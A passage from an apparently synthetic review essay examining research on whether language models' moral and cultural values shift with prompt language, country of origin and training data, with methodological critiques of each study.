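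Becoming more lenient moved the models further from the Chinese benchmark's answers. On the benchmark's dilemmas, they condemned the narrator about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent in the answers. That 50 per cent is a weak measure of Chinese judgments, because it comes from converting multiple-choice questions into guilty and not-guilty verdicts.

### Verdicts compared with those of native speakers

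Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025, revised September 2026) compared models with speakers more directly in *One Model, Many Morals*. They tested 13 open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Two of their four datasets were originally in English and one in Chinese, and a program translated these into the other languages. The fourth, UniMoral, has 194 items for each language, and annotators working in that language chose the better of two actions. The models reasoned step by step in the language of the prompt before giving a verdict. Farid and colleagues scored the verdicts by weighted F1, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect.

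On UniMoral, the models agreed with the annotators most in English, where they scored 0.75, and least in Hindi, where they scored 0.32. Arabic was also low, at 0.47, while Russian reached 0.57 and Chinese and Spanish were almost level at 0.62 and 0.63. Each language had its own dilemmas and annotators, so neither translation nor a single English answer key can explain this order. Working in Hindi did not make the models reflect Hindi speakers' judgments accurately.

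However, the scores don't show that the models applied the morals of English speakers to Hindi dilemmas. Choosing at random between two actions would score about 0.5 if each action was right about half the time. A model with thoroughly American values should score higher than that, because Americans and Indians agree about many dilemmas. A score of 0.32 suggests that many answers failed in some other way. Farid and colleagues print an example from another dataset in which the model's Hindi output contained no verdict that their program could read. If such failures were common, the Hindi score measures language skill and formatting as much as ethics.

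The results by model size partly fit this explanation. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models gained most in Arabic and Hindi, as they would if the small ones had struggled with those languages. But in the Gemma 4 family, the 26-billion-parameter model did worse in both languages than some smaller ones. The dilemmas themselves could also be a cause, since the English set may contain easier or less divisive cases. A useful baseline would be how often a single annotator agrees with the majority in each language. If Hindi speakers agreed with one another less than English speakers did, no model could be expected to score as well in Hindi.

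On the dataset from China, the models agreed best with the Chinese answers when the dilemmas were in Russian, scoring 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. Farid and colleagues point out that Chinese gained no advantage from being the original language. But each item asks whether one action is permissible, so guessing would again score about 0.5 if permissible and impermissible actions were equally common. The models may have been close to guessing in all these languages, in which case the order of the languages means little.

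### Ten ethical frameworks

Farid and colleagues also examined the reasons behind the verdicts. They had Llama 3.3 70B rate how strongly each of ten ethical frameworks influenced the explanations written by Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the best average score. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for overall well-being, carried the most weight in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, with 38 to 56 per cent of the total. In Hindi, deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties, carried the most weight, with 38 per cent. Farid and colleagues conclude that models reach different verdicts in different languages through largely shared, Western-oriented reasoning.

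The list of frameworks could itself have produced much of that convergence. It contains utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics, ethical egoism, care ethics, social contract theory, rights-based ethics, moral relativism, divine command theory and natural law. Most are standard headings in Western moral philosophy, and none is specific to Confucian, Hindu, Islamic or African thought. If a model wrote in Chinese that the child abroad should go home because a son's place is beside his ailing father, the rater would have to count this as duty, care or virtue. If the model added that the father might fall again, the rater could count the answer as utilitarian, because the definition it received starts with a focus on consequences. Almost any practical advice mentions consequences, so reasons from many traditions can be classified as utilitarian.

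An expert checked 40 of the ratings, 20 in each language, and the average error was 0.07 in English and 0.14 in Hindi. The expert used the same ten definitions, so the check could not reveal a missing category. The errors may also be large relative to the scores. If the ten scores for an answer add up to 1, the average score is 0.1, which is smaller than the average error in Hindi.

Some of the prompts also pushed the models towards an ethical framework. The Hindi prompt for the part on utilitarianism describes the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics and asks which action serves overall well-being. The Chinese prompt for another part defines deontology as being about duties and rules. Giving the same instructions in six languages makes the reasoning more likely to be similar across them.

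The fixed list and the prompts can't explain everything, because the same process gave different results for Hindi. To find out how much of the convergence is real, researchers could use only prompts that name no framework and have readers from each language community describe the reasons in their own words before anyone sorts them. If Chinese and Arabic readers still found mostly calculations of overall benefit, the case for convergence would be much stronger.

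In a separate analysis, Farid and colleagues used the human annotators' values instead of the list of frameworks, and tested whether those values predicted the models' choices on UniMoral. Across five values and six languages, they found four significant links out of a possible 30, when chance would produce one or two. English and Spanish each had a link with fairness, but in opposite directions. Russian had links with authority and sanctity, and Arabic, Chinese and Hindi had none. The result is more evidence against fidelity, although 194 items per language are too few to rule out modest links.

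### Tracing the answers to training text

If a model's answers in different languages use similar reasoning, the model might have copied that reasoning from the same documents. Farid and colleagues tested this with OLMo 2 32B, whose training text is public, and OLMoTrace, a tool that searches this text for word-for-word matches with a model's output. They traced 26,382 English answers, 6,072 Chinese answers to the Chinese dilemmas, and 970 answers to UniMoral in its five non-English languages.

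About 3 per cent of the words in the English answers overlapped with the training passages that the tool retrieved, and the overlap was similarly low in other languages. Most of the overlap was in the intermediate reasoning, and only about 1 per cent of it was in the verdicts. Right and wrong answers overlapped with the passages to the same extent, so copying did not seem to help the model. Farid and colleagues infer that the model draws general patterns from varied sources instead of reproducing its training text.

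The 3 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers set the tool's maximum "span density" to 0.05, and they use the same term for the overlap they report. If that setting limits how much matching text the tool returns, the figure could not have been much above 5 per cent. Word-for-word matching also misses paraphrase, so a model could take its whole argument about filial duty from an advice column without sharing any long phrase with it.

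The matched documents were mostly in the language of the answer, with shares of 97 per cent for English, 89 per cent for Chinese and 85 per cent for Spanish. For English, Chinese, Hindi and Russian, most matches also came from the corresponding cultural region, but the origin of many Arabic and Spanish matches was unclear. Farid and colleagues find it notable that the reasoning is so similar across languages when the sources are so local. But a Russian phrase rarely occurs outside Russian text, so the search was bound to find local documents. If the model had learned an argument in English and expressed it in Russian, the search would have missed the English source. The tracing therefore does not show whether non-English answers rest on reasoning learned from English text.

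### From languages to countries

Survey questions make it possible to compare many more populations. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 13 questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, each about whether an action is ever justifiable. They used each country's official questionnaires, in the languages of the local survey, and asked each question ten times. Where a survey had used several languages, they weighted the model's answers by each language's share of the interviews.

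The answers varied considerably between languages, and the groups of languages with similar answers did not match language families. The answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Western European countries. Vicario and colleagues then measured the distance between every pair of countries, once using the human answers and once using the model's. In the model's answers, WEIRD countries were closer to the rest of the world than they are in the surveys, while the distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. The variation between languages did not reproduce the differences between nations.

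Part of the lost diversity comes from the study's design. Countries surveyed only in Spanish all get the same model answers, whatever their people think, as do Egypt, Jordan and the other countries with Arabic questionnaires. Some WEIRD countries also share a language with non-WEIRD ones. In the Kenyan survey, 86 per cent of interviews were in English, so the model's answers for Kenya are mostly the same as its answers for Australia. Real Kenyans and Australians differ sharply, for example on the duty to care for ageing parents. Brazil and Portugal also share a language. Repeating the comparison without pairs that share a language would show how much of the convergence remains.

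The pattern also depended on the topic. The model condemned tax cheating, bribery and similar offences in nearly every language, more strictly than people do. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers clustered around the values typical of WEIRD countries. Vicario and colleagues describe the result for other countries inconsistently. In one place, they write that the model was more restrictive than local people, but a shift towards the more accepting WEIRD countries would usually make it more permissive. The more permissive reading fits their overall account better, and these topics drive most of the convergence they report.

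Political violence was the exception, with the model's answers differing more between countries than people's answers do. The study asked only one question on this topic, so a small difference in how each translation conveys "violence" could explain the result. If so, the model's answers varied with the wording and didn't reflect real differences in opinion between the populations, which largely agreed. The study covers only one small model, and survey answers are sensitive to wording in any language.

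### Separating the language from the country

Jeripity Venkata designed the audit of personal advice to separate the effect of a prompt's language from that of a statement such as "I am from India". Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini received the ten dilemmas in English and in the local language, each with and without the country named. The table shows the average scores out of 5, where higher means more individualist. The baseline, in English with no country named, was 4.23.

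| Country | Local language, no country named | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| Nigeria (English) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
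| Average | 3.94 | 3.74 | 3.71 |

The Nigerian results offer a rough check on noise because the local-language prompts for Nigeria were in English. The prompt that named no country was identical to the one that produced the 4.23 baseline, but it scored 4.17. The two prompts that named Nigeria were also identical to each other and scored 3.77 and 3.78. Differences of a few hundredths are therefore meaningless. The 0.06 gap between 4.23 and 4.17 may come from the scoring models, which were told that the user was American in one case and Nigerian in the other.

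Hindi had a large effect even when no country was named. The other seven local languages averaged 4.01, only a little below the baseline, and naming the country in English usually had a stronger effect than using its language. Language had a small effect on average, but the models responded to it differently. When prompts in both languages named the country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant change. Claude and Gemini can both have moved towards the speakers' own views only if those views lie between the two models' positions.

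These shifts are small. After correcting for testing three models, Claude's would be borderline and Gemini's would no longer be significant. The audit used Google Translate for its prompts, and a formal Hindi translation may lead to more deferential advice than casual English, regardless of what the model knows about India. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges both the translation problem and the possible effect of formality. Comparing professional Hindi translations in formal and casual registers would test whether formality explains the Hindi shift.

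Naming a country in a prompt often changes a model's answers substantially, and more than switching language does, but not always towards the views of people in that country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compared prompts that differed only in language with prompts that also named the user's country, asked the model to play someone from there, or asked it to predict how people there would answer. For three of the four models, asking for a prediction moved answers in the right direction most reliably. The gains were mostly on topics such as religion and gender roles, while the models still had difficulty with trust in institutions and views of democracy.

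### Everyday advice in translation

Most users ask for advice without mentioning a culture. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, based 20 questions of this kind on real English conversations with a chatbot, covering topics such as health, business and education. Five small to medium-sized models answered each question ten times in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese.

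Jain and Chopra then translated all the answers into English and had another model assign each one to a culture: Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish. The model matched most answers to the culture associated with the original language. The language of the question had therefore affected the content of the advice, and the effect was still detectable after translation.

The study does not show what kind of content that was. An answer about starting a business that mentions rupees and an Indian tax form is easy to recognise as Indian and is probably more useful in Delhi than one about dollars, but its advice could still be to put personal ambition before family. The six categories also did not include one for answers with no particular culture, so the classifying model may have relied on faint clues, such as a phrase that sounded translated. To test for values, researchers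 could remove names, places and currencies from the translated answers and see whether readers could still identify the culture from the advice.

The quality of the answers also varied by language, along with their cultural content. A scoring model consistently rated answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew lower than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. To check whether the scorer was biased against Hindi text, Jain and Chopra translated some answers in both directions. English answers translated into Hindi scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English, which suggests that the original Hindi answers were worse. A Hindi speaker may therefore have to choose between advice with more local detail and advice of higher quality.

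They also measured the effect of random changes to the questions, a kind of baseline that many language comparisons lack. Qwen3-14B answered questions about the customs of 29 regions in all six languages, and its accuracy for each region depended strongly on the language. Adding random strings of characters to the questions lowered its accuracy but did not produce comparable differences, so language had the larger effect, at least for factual questions.

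### Real conversations

The tests described so far used questions that researchers had written or selected. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examined 309,815 conversations in which users had brought Claude a subjective task, such as deciding whether to take a new job. The sample included about 5,000 conversations for each combination of the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai and three models, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

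Anthropic took 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's answers and grouped them by hand into 339. Claude then read each conversation and marked which of the 339 appeared in the answers. Anthropic used a statistical method to find four axes along which these values tended to vary together. The axes run from deference to caution, from warmth to rigor, from depth to brevity, and from candor to execution, meaning the delivery of a polished and confident result. Before comparing languages, Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

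Together, the four axes capture 15 per cent of the variation in the values. They would have captured only about 1 per cent if the 339 values had varied independently, so they reflect real patterns. But because they don't capture the other 85 per cent, Claude could still give different advice about marriage or ageing parents in two languages with the same position on all four axes.

The languages differed most on warmth and rigor. Claude's answers leaned furthest towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, with more polite language, humour and praise for the user's ideas. They leaned furthest towards rigor in English and Russian, where Claude more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. English and Arabic were on opposite sides of all four axes. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian,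 and come away with different impressions of how good it is.

The study has the advantage of covering what people really ask, but the people asking differ from one language to another. The controls can adjust only for differences that Claude's labels capture, and a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker with the same topic and stated values may still differ in age, mood or politeness. Claude may also apply the labels unevenly. If Claude, having learned mostly from English, labels ordinary courtesy in Hindi as warmth, part of the difference comes from the labelling. Translating a sample of conversations and labelling them again would test for this bias.

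If Hindi speakers mention family duty more often and Claude responds to it, controlling for the user's values also removes part of the resulting difference between languages. The remaining difference is how Claude's manner changes with language beyond what the user's values would predict. This is a good measure of unrequested variation, but it leaves out some of the adaptation that a culturally faithful model should show.

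With roughly 15,500 conversations per language, the study can also detect average differences too small for a single user to notice. For scale, the largest shift Anthropic reports between Claude models is 0.24 standard deviations, for the caution of Opus 4.7. Anthropic describes these shifts as small compared with the variation between conversations.

Anthropic does not know what causes the differences between languages. It suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, and that some languages may be overrepresented in certain kinds of writing, such as professional documents. Claude's warmth in Hindi would then come from weaker training under the first explanation, or from the kinds of text available under the second. Neither explanation requires Claude to have learned how Hindi speakers think advice should be given.

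Anthropic also doesn't know how much variation is desirable. Its comparison has no human baseline, such as how Hindi-speaking advisers balance encouragement and criticism, so greater warmth in Hindi could be good manners or a stereotype. Anthropic proposes asking users what they want, which would help if the questions separate tone from substance. An entrepreneur in Delhi may appreciate a kind opening but still want to be told as clearly as an entrepreneur in Moscow that the business plan will lose money.

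## Models built in different countries and on different mixes of languages

Companies in China, India and elsewhere now build their own language models, partly on text that American developers use less. If training text determines a model's default, a Chinese model should answer more like people in China than an American model does, and an Indian model more like people in India. Comparing finished models is a natural experiment, one that uses differences the researchers did not create. It is easy to do because anyone can query a released model, but models from different countries also differ in size, age and post-training.

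### Chinese and American models

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two questionnaires to ten models from Chinese companies and ten from American ones. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, such as one about teaching children to be loyal to their country. The other consisted of 19 World Values Survey questions on whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty are ever justifiable. The human answers came from about 1,000 people for the first questionnaire and 5,200 for the second, roughly half Chinese and half American.

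The researchers standardised the ratings of each person and each model, so that a habit of giving high ratings would not count as a difference in values. They then scored similarity from −1 (opposite patterns of answers) to 1 (identical patterns).

Both American and Chinese models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people on both questionnaires, even though the comparison with Chinese participants used the models' answers in Chinese. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans was on average 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, and this gap was only about 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. On the moral questionnaire, the models' country of origin made no detectable difference to the gap.

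Other changes had larger but still small effects. Asking the survey questions in a population's language raised the models' similarity to that population by 0.04, and so did telling a model that it was a Chinese or American national. Building the model in the same country as the population added less than 0.01.

On the moral questionnaire, the average Chinese answers are slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, so a model that matched the Chinese average exactly would seem to lean American. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that each of the 20 models leaned further toward the American side than the Chinese average did. The World Values Survey questions don't have this problem, but five models, including ERNIE 4.5 and GPT-4o, refused to answer some of them and were left out of the main comparison.

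*The American Ghost in the Machine* reports a similar result from a different survey, Hofstede's questionnaire on national cultures. Its 24 questions score each population on six dimensions, including individualism and power distance, which is how far people accept unequal power. The researchers ran the survey 50 times on each of eight models and added up the gaps between a model's six scores and a country's.

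When no culture was specified, DeepSeek V3.1 was closer to the United States than to any of the other five countries, and closer to the United States than any other model was. Its total distance was 52 points, or about 9 per dimension, compared with 87 for GPT-5. DeepSeek's models averaged more than 40 points per dimension from China. Two American models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, were closest to Iran, at 89 and 68 points.

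*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025), a companion study of six models, also varied the language and the stated nationality. DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 stayed closer to the United States than to China in all six combinations, including when the researchers asked in Chinese and specified a Chinese respondent. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, when asked in Chinese, was the only model that matched China closely.

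Both studies found that DeepSeek leaned towards the United States and GPT-4 leaned away from it, but the exact distances are less reliable. Hofstede's formulas include constants that researchers choose so that the results centre on 50, so a model's scores depend partly on which other models and prompts are in the study. DeepSeek V3 was farther from the United States than V3.1 in the first study (97 points against 52) but closer in the second (69 against 76). The second study also used fewer repeats and asked about "the average person".

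### Evidence that origin matters

Several other comparisons found the difference that the training-text explanation predicts. In a four-page workshop paper, *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) report that Western models consistently put autonomy first while Chinese models favoured harmony. They attribute this to "cultural imprinting" in both pretraining and training on human feedback. Comparing finished models cannot show how much each stage contributed.

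*The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with Baidu's ERNIE Bot on 200 prompts, half about individualism and half about power distance. On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT-4 scored 1.21 for individualism and ERNIE scored −0.89. For power distance, GPT-4 scored −1.05 and ERNIE scored 0.76.

One prompt described Meiling, an engineer who had a chance to lead a career-defining project of her own while her team needed help with a deadline. GPT-4 advised her to give the team a little time and keep the rest for her project. ERNIE told her to put the team first, because "the success of the collective is more important than any individual's ambition".

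These are large differences in the expected direction, but they come from one model on each side, and each model answered each prompt only once. The method section describes the Chinese model only as a leading one such as ERNIE Bot or Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, while the results name ERNIE. The statistical test shows that the two models answered these prompts differently. Their training text, their post-training or the companies' rules for sensitive topics could explain the difference. A later ERNIE model was among the 20 that answered more like Americans on the moral questionnaire.

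In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) asked two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese models (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) whether they agreed with 281 statements from the debate website Kialo. The researchers converted the answers to scores on Hofstede's dimensions. For example, the American models generally agreed that "unpaid internships should be banned", while the Chinese models tended to disagree, which counted as greater acceptance of unequal power. On all six dimensions, the two groups of models differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people do.

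However, this comparison includes only the statements on which the two groups gave different answers. If the groups agreed on 250 of the 281 statements, for example, the other 31 could show a clear Chinese–American contrast even though the models' answers were nearly the same overall. The comparison can therefore indicate the direction of the difference, but not its size. The researchers also questioned each model in its home language for this comparison, although they report that switching languages changed the models' values little.

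The conversion to cultural scores is also uncertain. The same four models rated what agreement with each statement indicated. When human annotators scored a sample, their ratings for power distance differed by an average of 1.16 points on a scale from −2 to 2. For example, someone might oppose a ban on unpaid internships because they dislike regulation, regardless of their views on hierarchy.

These results are compatible with those of Haslett and colleagues. Chinese models could share most of the American models' lean and still differ slightly in the Chinese direction. A study that compares all the answers would then find mostly the shared lean, while one that keeps only the answers on which the models disagree would find mostly the difference.

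### Indian models

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models built for Indian users with six general ones, including GPT-4o. Some of the Indian models were Western models that Indian developers had trained further, so the researchers could also compare these with the originals. They used four sets of human data: the ten questions behind the World Values Survey's cultural map, 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ, a quiz on customs, and a set of etiquette scenarios.

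When asked in English with no country named, every Indian model was further from India on the cultural map than the United States is. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that an average American is a better stand-in for Indian values than any of these models. The comparison is a little unfair because, like Pourdavood's, it measures a single respondent against national averages. But the general models had the same disadvantage, and the Indian models did no better.

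The opinion questions avoid part of this problem because they compare whole distributions of answers. Three of the Indian models leaned significantly towards American opinion, and the other three were roughly neutral. When asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, 30 per cent of Indians said very good and 17 per cent said very bad. Sarvam-M, one of the strongest Indian models, gave "very bad" a probability of 98 per cent, compared with the American figure of 63 per cent. Asking in Hindi produced a small but significant lean towards India in two models.

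Further training on Indian-language data did little to improve knowledge of India. The table shows quiz accuracy before and after this training, and guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Original model | Indian model | Questions about India | Questions about the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 7B | Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma 7B | Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
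| Mistral 3.1 24B | Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

On etiquette questions that named only the country, Sarvam-M was 35 per cent accurate for India, about what guessing would achieve, compared with 61 per cent for Mistral. In one scenario, a guest at a dinner in India passes the salt with only her left hand. Mistral correctly judged this unacceptable, but Sarvam-M judged it acceptable. Sarvam-M was 4 points more accurate than Mistral on American etiquette, so it was not worse at the task in general.

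Agarwal and colleagues compared regional models with the original companies' instruction-tuned versions, but developers often train regional models from versions without instruction tuning. Some of the losses may therefore come from weaker instruction tuning rather than from the Indian text.

The researchers also tested whether Sarvam-M, an Indian model, helps people write in a more Indian way. They asked 115 Indian participants to write short texts, three of them about a favourite food, festival and public figure. Some wrote unaided, and others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. For food and public figures, 92 per cent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions, such as pizza or Oprah Winfrey, were not Indian. The model also suggested a barbecue to a participant who had chosen Indian Independence Day as a favourite festival.

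Telling Sarvam-M that the user was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but it still described the food and festivals in generic or exotic terms, such as "spices that tell a story". Essays written with Sarvam-M's help were only slightly more similar to unaided Indian writing than those written with GPT-4o (0.575 compared with 0.559).

Agarwal and colleagues suspect the training data. According to the developers' reports, almost every Indian model relied on instruction data that was either translated from English or tiny compared with the original pretraining text. Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra, for example, all used instructions machine-translated from English. Such data teaches a model to give English-language advice in Hindi, so these models are a poor test of what a large amount of original Indian writing would do. Krutrim-2 may be a better test, because an Indian company seems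 to have pretrained it from scratch. It still leaned towards American opinion, which may mean that the mix of text it learned from mattered more than where the company is based.

There is even less evidence on Arabic models. Agarwal and colleagues mention Jais, a model for Arabic speakers, but do not test it, and AceGPT has no position on the cultural map.

### Models trained on more languages

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested BLOOM, an open model trained on 46 languages, against GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen. For each model, they ranked countries by how closely its answers matched those of World Values Survey respondents there, then compared that ranking with the countries' rankings on each of the five WEIRD traits. In the first five rows below, 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The last row gives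 the share of answers that conflicted with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Educated | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Industrialised | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Rich | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Democratic | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
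| Rights violations | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 15.6% | 14.0% |

BLOOM and Qwen match WEIRD populations less closely than the other models do, most clearly on the Western and democratic measures. All their figures are positive, so they still lean toward WEIRD populations. Zhou and colleagues attribute BLOOM's weaker lean to its many training languages. But a model that often picked an option at random would also have a weaker lean, without representing any culture more accurately. Comparing how well BLOOM's answers and random answers fit particular non-Western countries would help separate the two explanations.

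Zhou and colleagues also conclude that the less WEIRD models are more likely to give answers that violate human rights, for instance by agreeing that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. The table only weakly supports this. Qwen's violation rate is almost the same as that of GPT-3.5, which they consider the most WEIRD of the five models. Under the human rights declaration of the Southeast Asian association ASEAN, GPT-3.5 had more violations than either BLOOM or Qwen. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM themselves judged the answers by majority vote, and in a check of 150 answers they disagreed with the human verdict about 9 per cent of the time, which is more than the differences between the models.

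How well a model knows a language could matter more than how many languages it knows. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, with three models each from Google's Gemma, OpenAI's GPT and the open OLMo family. They told each model to imagine asking ten people about a topic and write down the replies. Another model then labelled each reply as in favour, against or neither. The topic's score was the share in favour after leaving out the replies that were neither, so seven in favour, one against and two neither gave 7/8. A model fitted a population well if its scores ranked the topics in the same order as the share of real people in favour.

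They then used a regression to estimate how this fit changed with a model's results on language benchmarks. The regression had a separate slope for each model family in each language and a separate baseline for each model, and it controlled for how consistently the model answered. They found no consistent link. Better benchmark results went with better fit in all four languages for the Gemma family, but only in Danish and Dutch for the OLMo family. For the OpenAI models, the link was negative in English and Portuguese and not significant in Danish or Dutch.

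Each slope is based on only three models, so another difference between them could have produced it. The OpenAI models, for instance, differ in post-training as well as language skill. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language skill may help up to a threshold, beyond which the preferences of developers and raters matter more.

They also compared each model's fit with the United States and with the countries where the language is native. An earlier version of the paper, which covered only the Gemma and OpenAI models, had very different results. The table gives the number of models that fit the United States better.

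| Language | Earlier version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | 3 of 6 | 1 of 9 |
| Dutch | 5 of 6 | 0 of 9 |
| English | 6 of 6 | 9 of 9 |
| Portuguese | 0 of 6 | 9 of 9 |

The Dutch count fell from five to zero after the researchers added three OLMo models, replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4.1 mini as the model that labels the replies, and revised parts of the scoring. Adding the OLMo models cannot explain the drop. Whichever of the other changes was responsible, the method affected the result more than the choice of models tested.

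In the published version, Rystrøm and colleagues propose that models do better in Danish and Dutch because each language is spoken mainly in one country, so its training text is more uniform. This fits the idea that language acts as a cultural cue, which works best when it points to a single tradition. But the values models express are often close to northern European ones, whatever the language. GPT-4o's default was close to Finland, and Claude Sonnet 4 matched the Netherlands better than the United States. A model that gave the same northern European answers in every language would seem well adapted to Danish and Dutch, and badly adapted to Brazilian Portuguese. Comparing a model's English answers with Danish and Dutch opinion would test this explanation.

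### Why the results disagree

The type of question explains some of the disagreement. A forced choice between a team and a career can reveal a contrast that a general rating does not. Fenech-Borg and colleagues found that such dilemmas produced more extreme scores than sentence completion for both GPT-4 and ERNIE. Khan and colleagues had already shown that smaller changes, such as reordering the options, can shift a model's cultural position.

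A model described as "Chinese" or "Indian" may also have a largely Western training history. An Indian model adapted from Llama or Mistral keeps most of what the original learned. A model pretrained from scratch can still pick up an American default if its developer fine-tunes it on an American assistant's answers, just as a small Llama model took on GPT-3.5's neutrality. Developers seldom publish enough about their data for outsiders to rule this out.

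Post-training can create differences between models from different countries as well as remove them. Haslett and colleagues note that the Chinese government requires models made in China to embed socialist values. A developer could meet that requirement through fine-tuning, without changing the pretraining text. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that Qwen models mentioned China much more often after post-training. A Chinese model that favours harmony may therefore have learned to do so from Chinese books, Chinese raters or a company's rules.

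A lack of difference between models does not prove that their training text is irrelevant either. Suppose Chinese traditions supply 5 per cent of an American developer's text on family advice and 30 per cent of a Chinese developer's, and American traditions supply the rest. If post-training cubes these shares and rescales them to total 100 per cent, the American model gives the Chinese answer about once in 7,000 conversations and the Chinese model gives it about 7 times in 100. Both models would look American, even though one had six times the share of Chinese text. This would not explain why Chinese models still lean American when asked in Chinese, where the language should be a strong cue, unless much of their Chinese text or fine-tuning data reflects American assumptions.

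These comparisons show that building a model in China or India is not enough to give it a local default. They can't show how much original local text would be enough, because no two of the models differ only in their training text. Finding that out takes training experiments that change only the data. Like the surveys and country counts, these comparisons also can't show whether a model combines traditions.

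## Changing the training data: corpus audits and controlled experiments

Researchers need to know what a model's training data contains before changing it. Sahu and colleagues audited public datasets from every stage of training, along with people's conversations with finished assistants. They used Command A, a language model from Cohere, to label each item by subject, task, place and cultural content. The cultural labels cover knowledge (such as the meaning of a festival), preferences, social dynamics (such as how to approach strangers in the United States) and bias, and a general label covers topics like food, holidays and translation. The table gives the share of items with at least one cultural label.

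| Dataset | Type | Items labelled | Cultural content |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning | 1.51 million | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 62,000 | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning practice | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| ShareLM | Users' conversations | 2.91 million | 24% |

Sahu and colleagues call the decline after pretraining the "culture funnel". They say developers fill the later stages with mathematics, code and other technical material, which leaves the assistant with little training on culture. Culture comes up about twice as often in what users write as in the Dolci prompts.

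Part of the drop from 65 to 12 per cent comes from how they counted. They labelled whole web documents of up to 5,000 tokens, but only the user's side of the post-training examples, and a long document is more likely to mention a holiday than a one-line request is. The pretraining sample also contains at most 100,000 English documents, so at least 88 per cent of it is in other languages, whereas many developers train mostly on English.

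Counting only prompts also misses the examples that matter most for a default. Sahu and colleagues assume that a good answer to a cultural prompt will also have cultural content. But a prompt about ageing parents that names no country might get no cultural label, even if the example answer is that the child should put their career first. A model could learn a view of family life from examples that the audit doesn't count as cultural.

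The change in subjects explains about 14 of the 53 percentage points by which the cultural share drops from CulturaX to Dolci. Mathematics makes up 42 per cent of the Dolci items and 89 per cent of OpenThoughts, but less than 0.1 per cent of the CulturaX sample. If Dolci had CulturaX's mix of subjects but kept its own cultural share within each one, its overall share would be about 26 per cent. The cultural share also falls within subjects, for example from 88 to 49 per cent in the humanities and arts. The shorter texts may account for much of the remaining drop.

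The decline isn't steady either. Sahu and colleagues write that preference data contain less culture than fine-tuning data, but their totals are 18 per cent for preference data and 12 per cent for fine-tuning data. UltraFeedback, the preference dataset, has the lower share in seven of the 11 subjects, but its total is higher because it contains much less mathematics.

### What a cultural label measures

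Most of the cultural items in these datasets are labelled "knowledge" or "general", and many have little to do with values. Command A gave a cultural label to 95 per cent of translation requests, including one to translate a knight's final confrontation with a king into Brazilian Portuguese. A request like this may teach a model how Brazilians write, but not what they think children owe their parents. Translation requests make up about 28 per cent of all the cultural items in the post-training data and user conversations.

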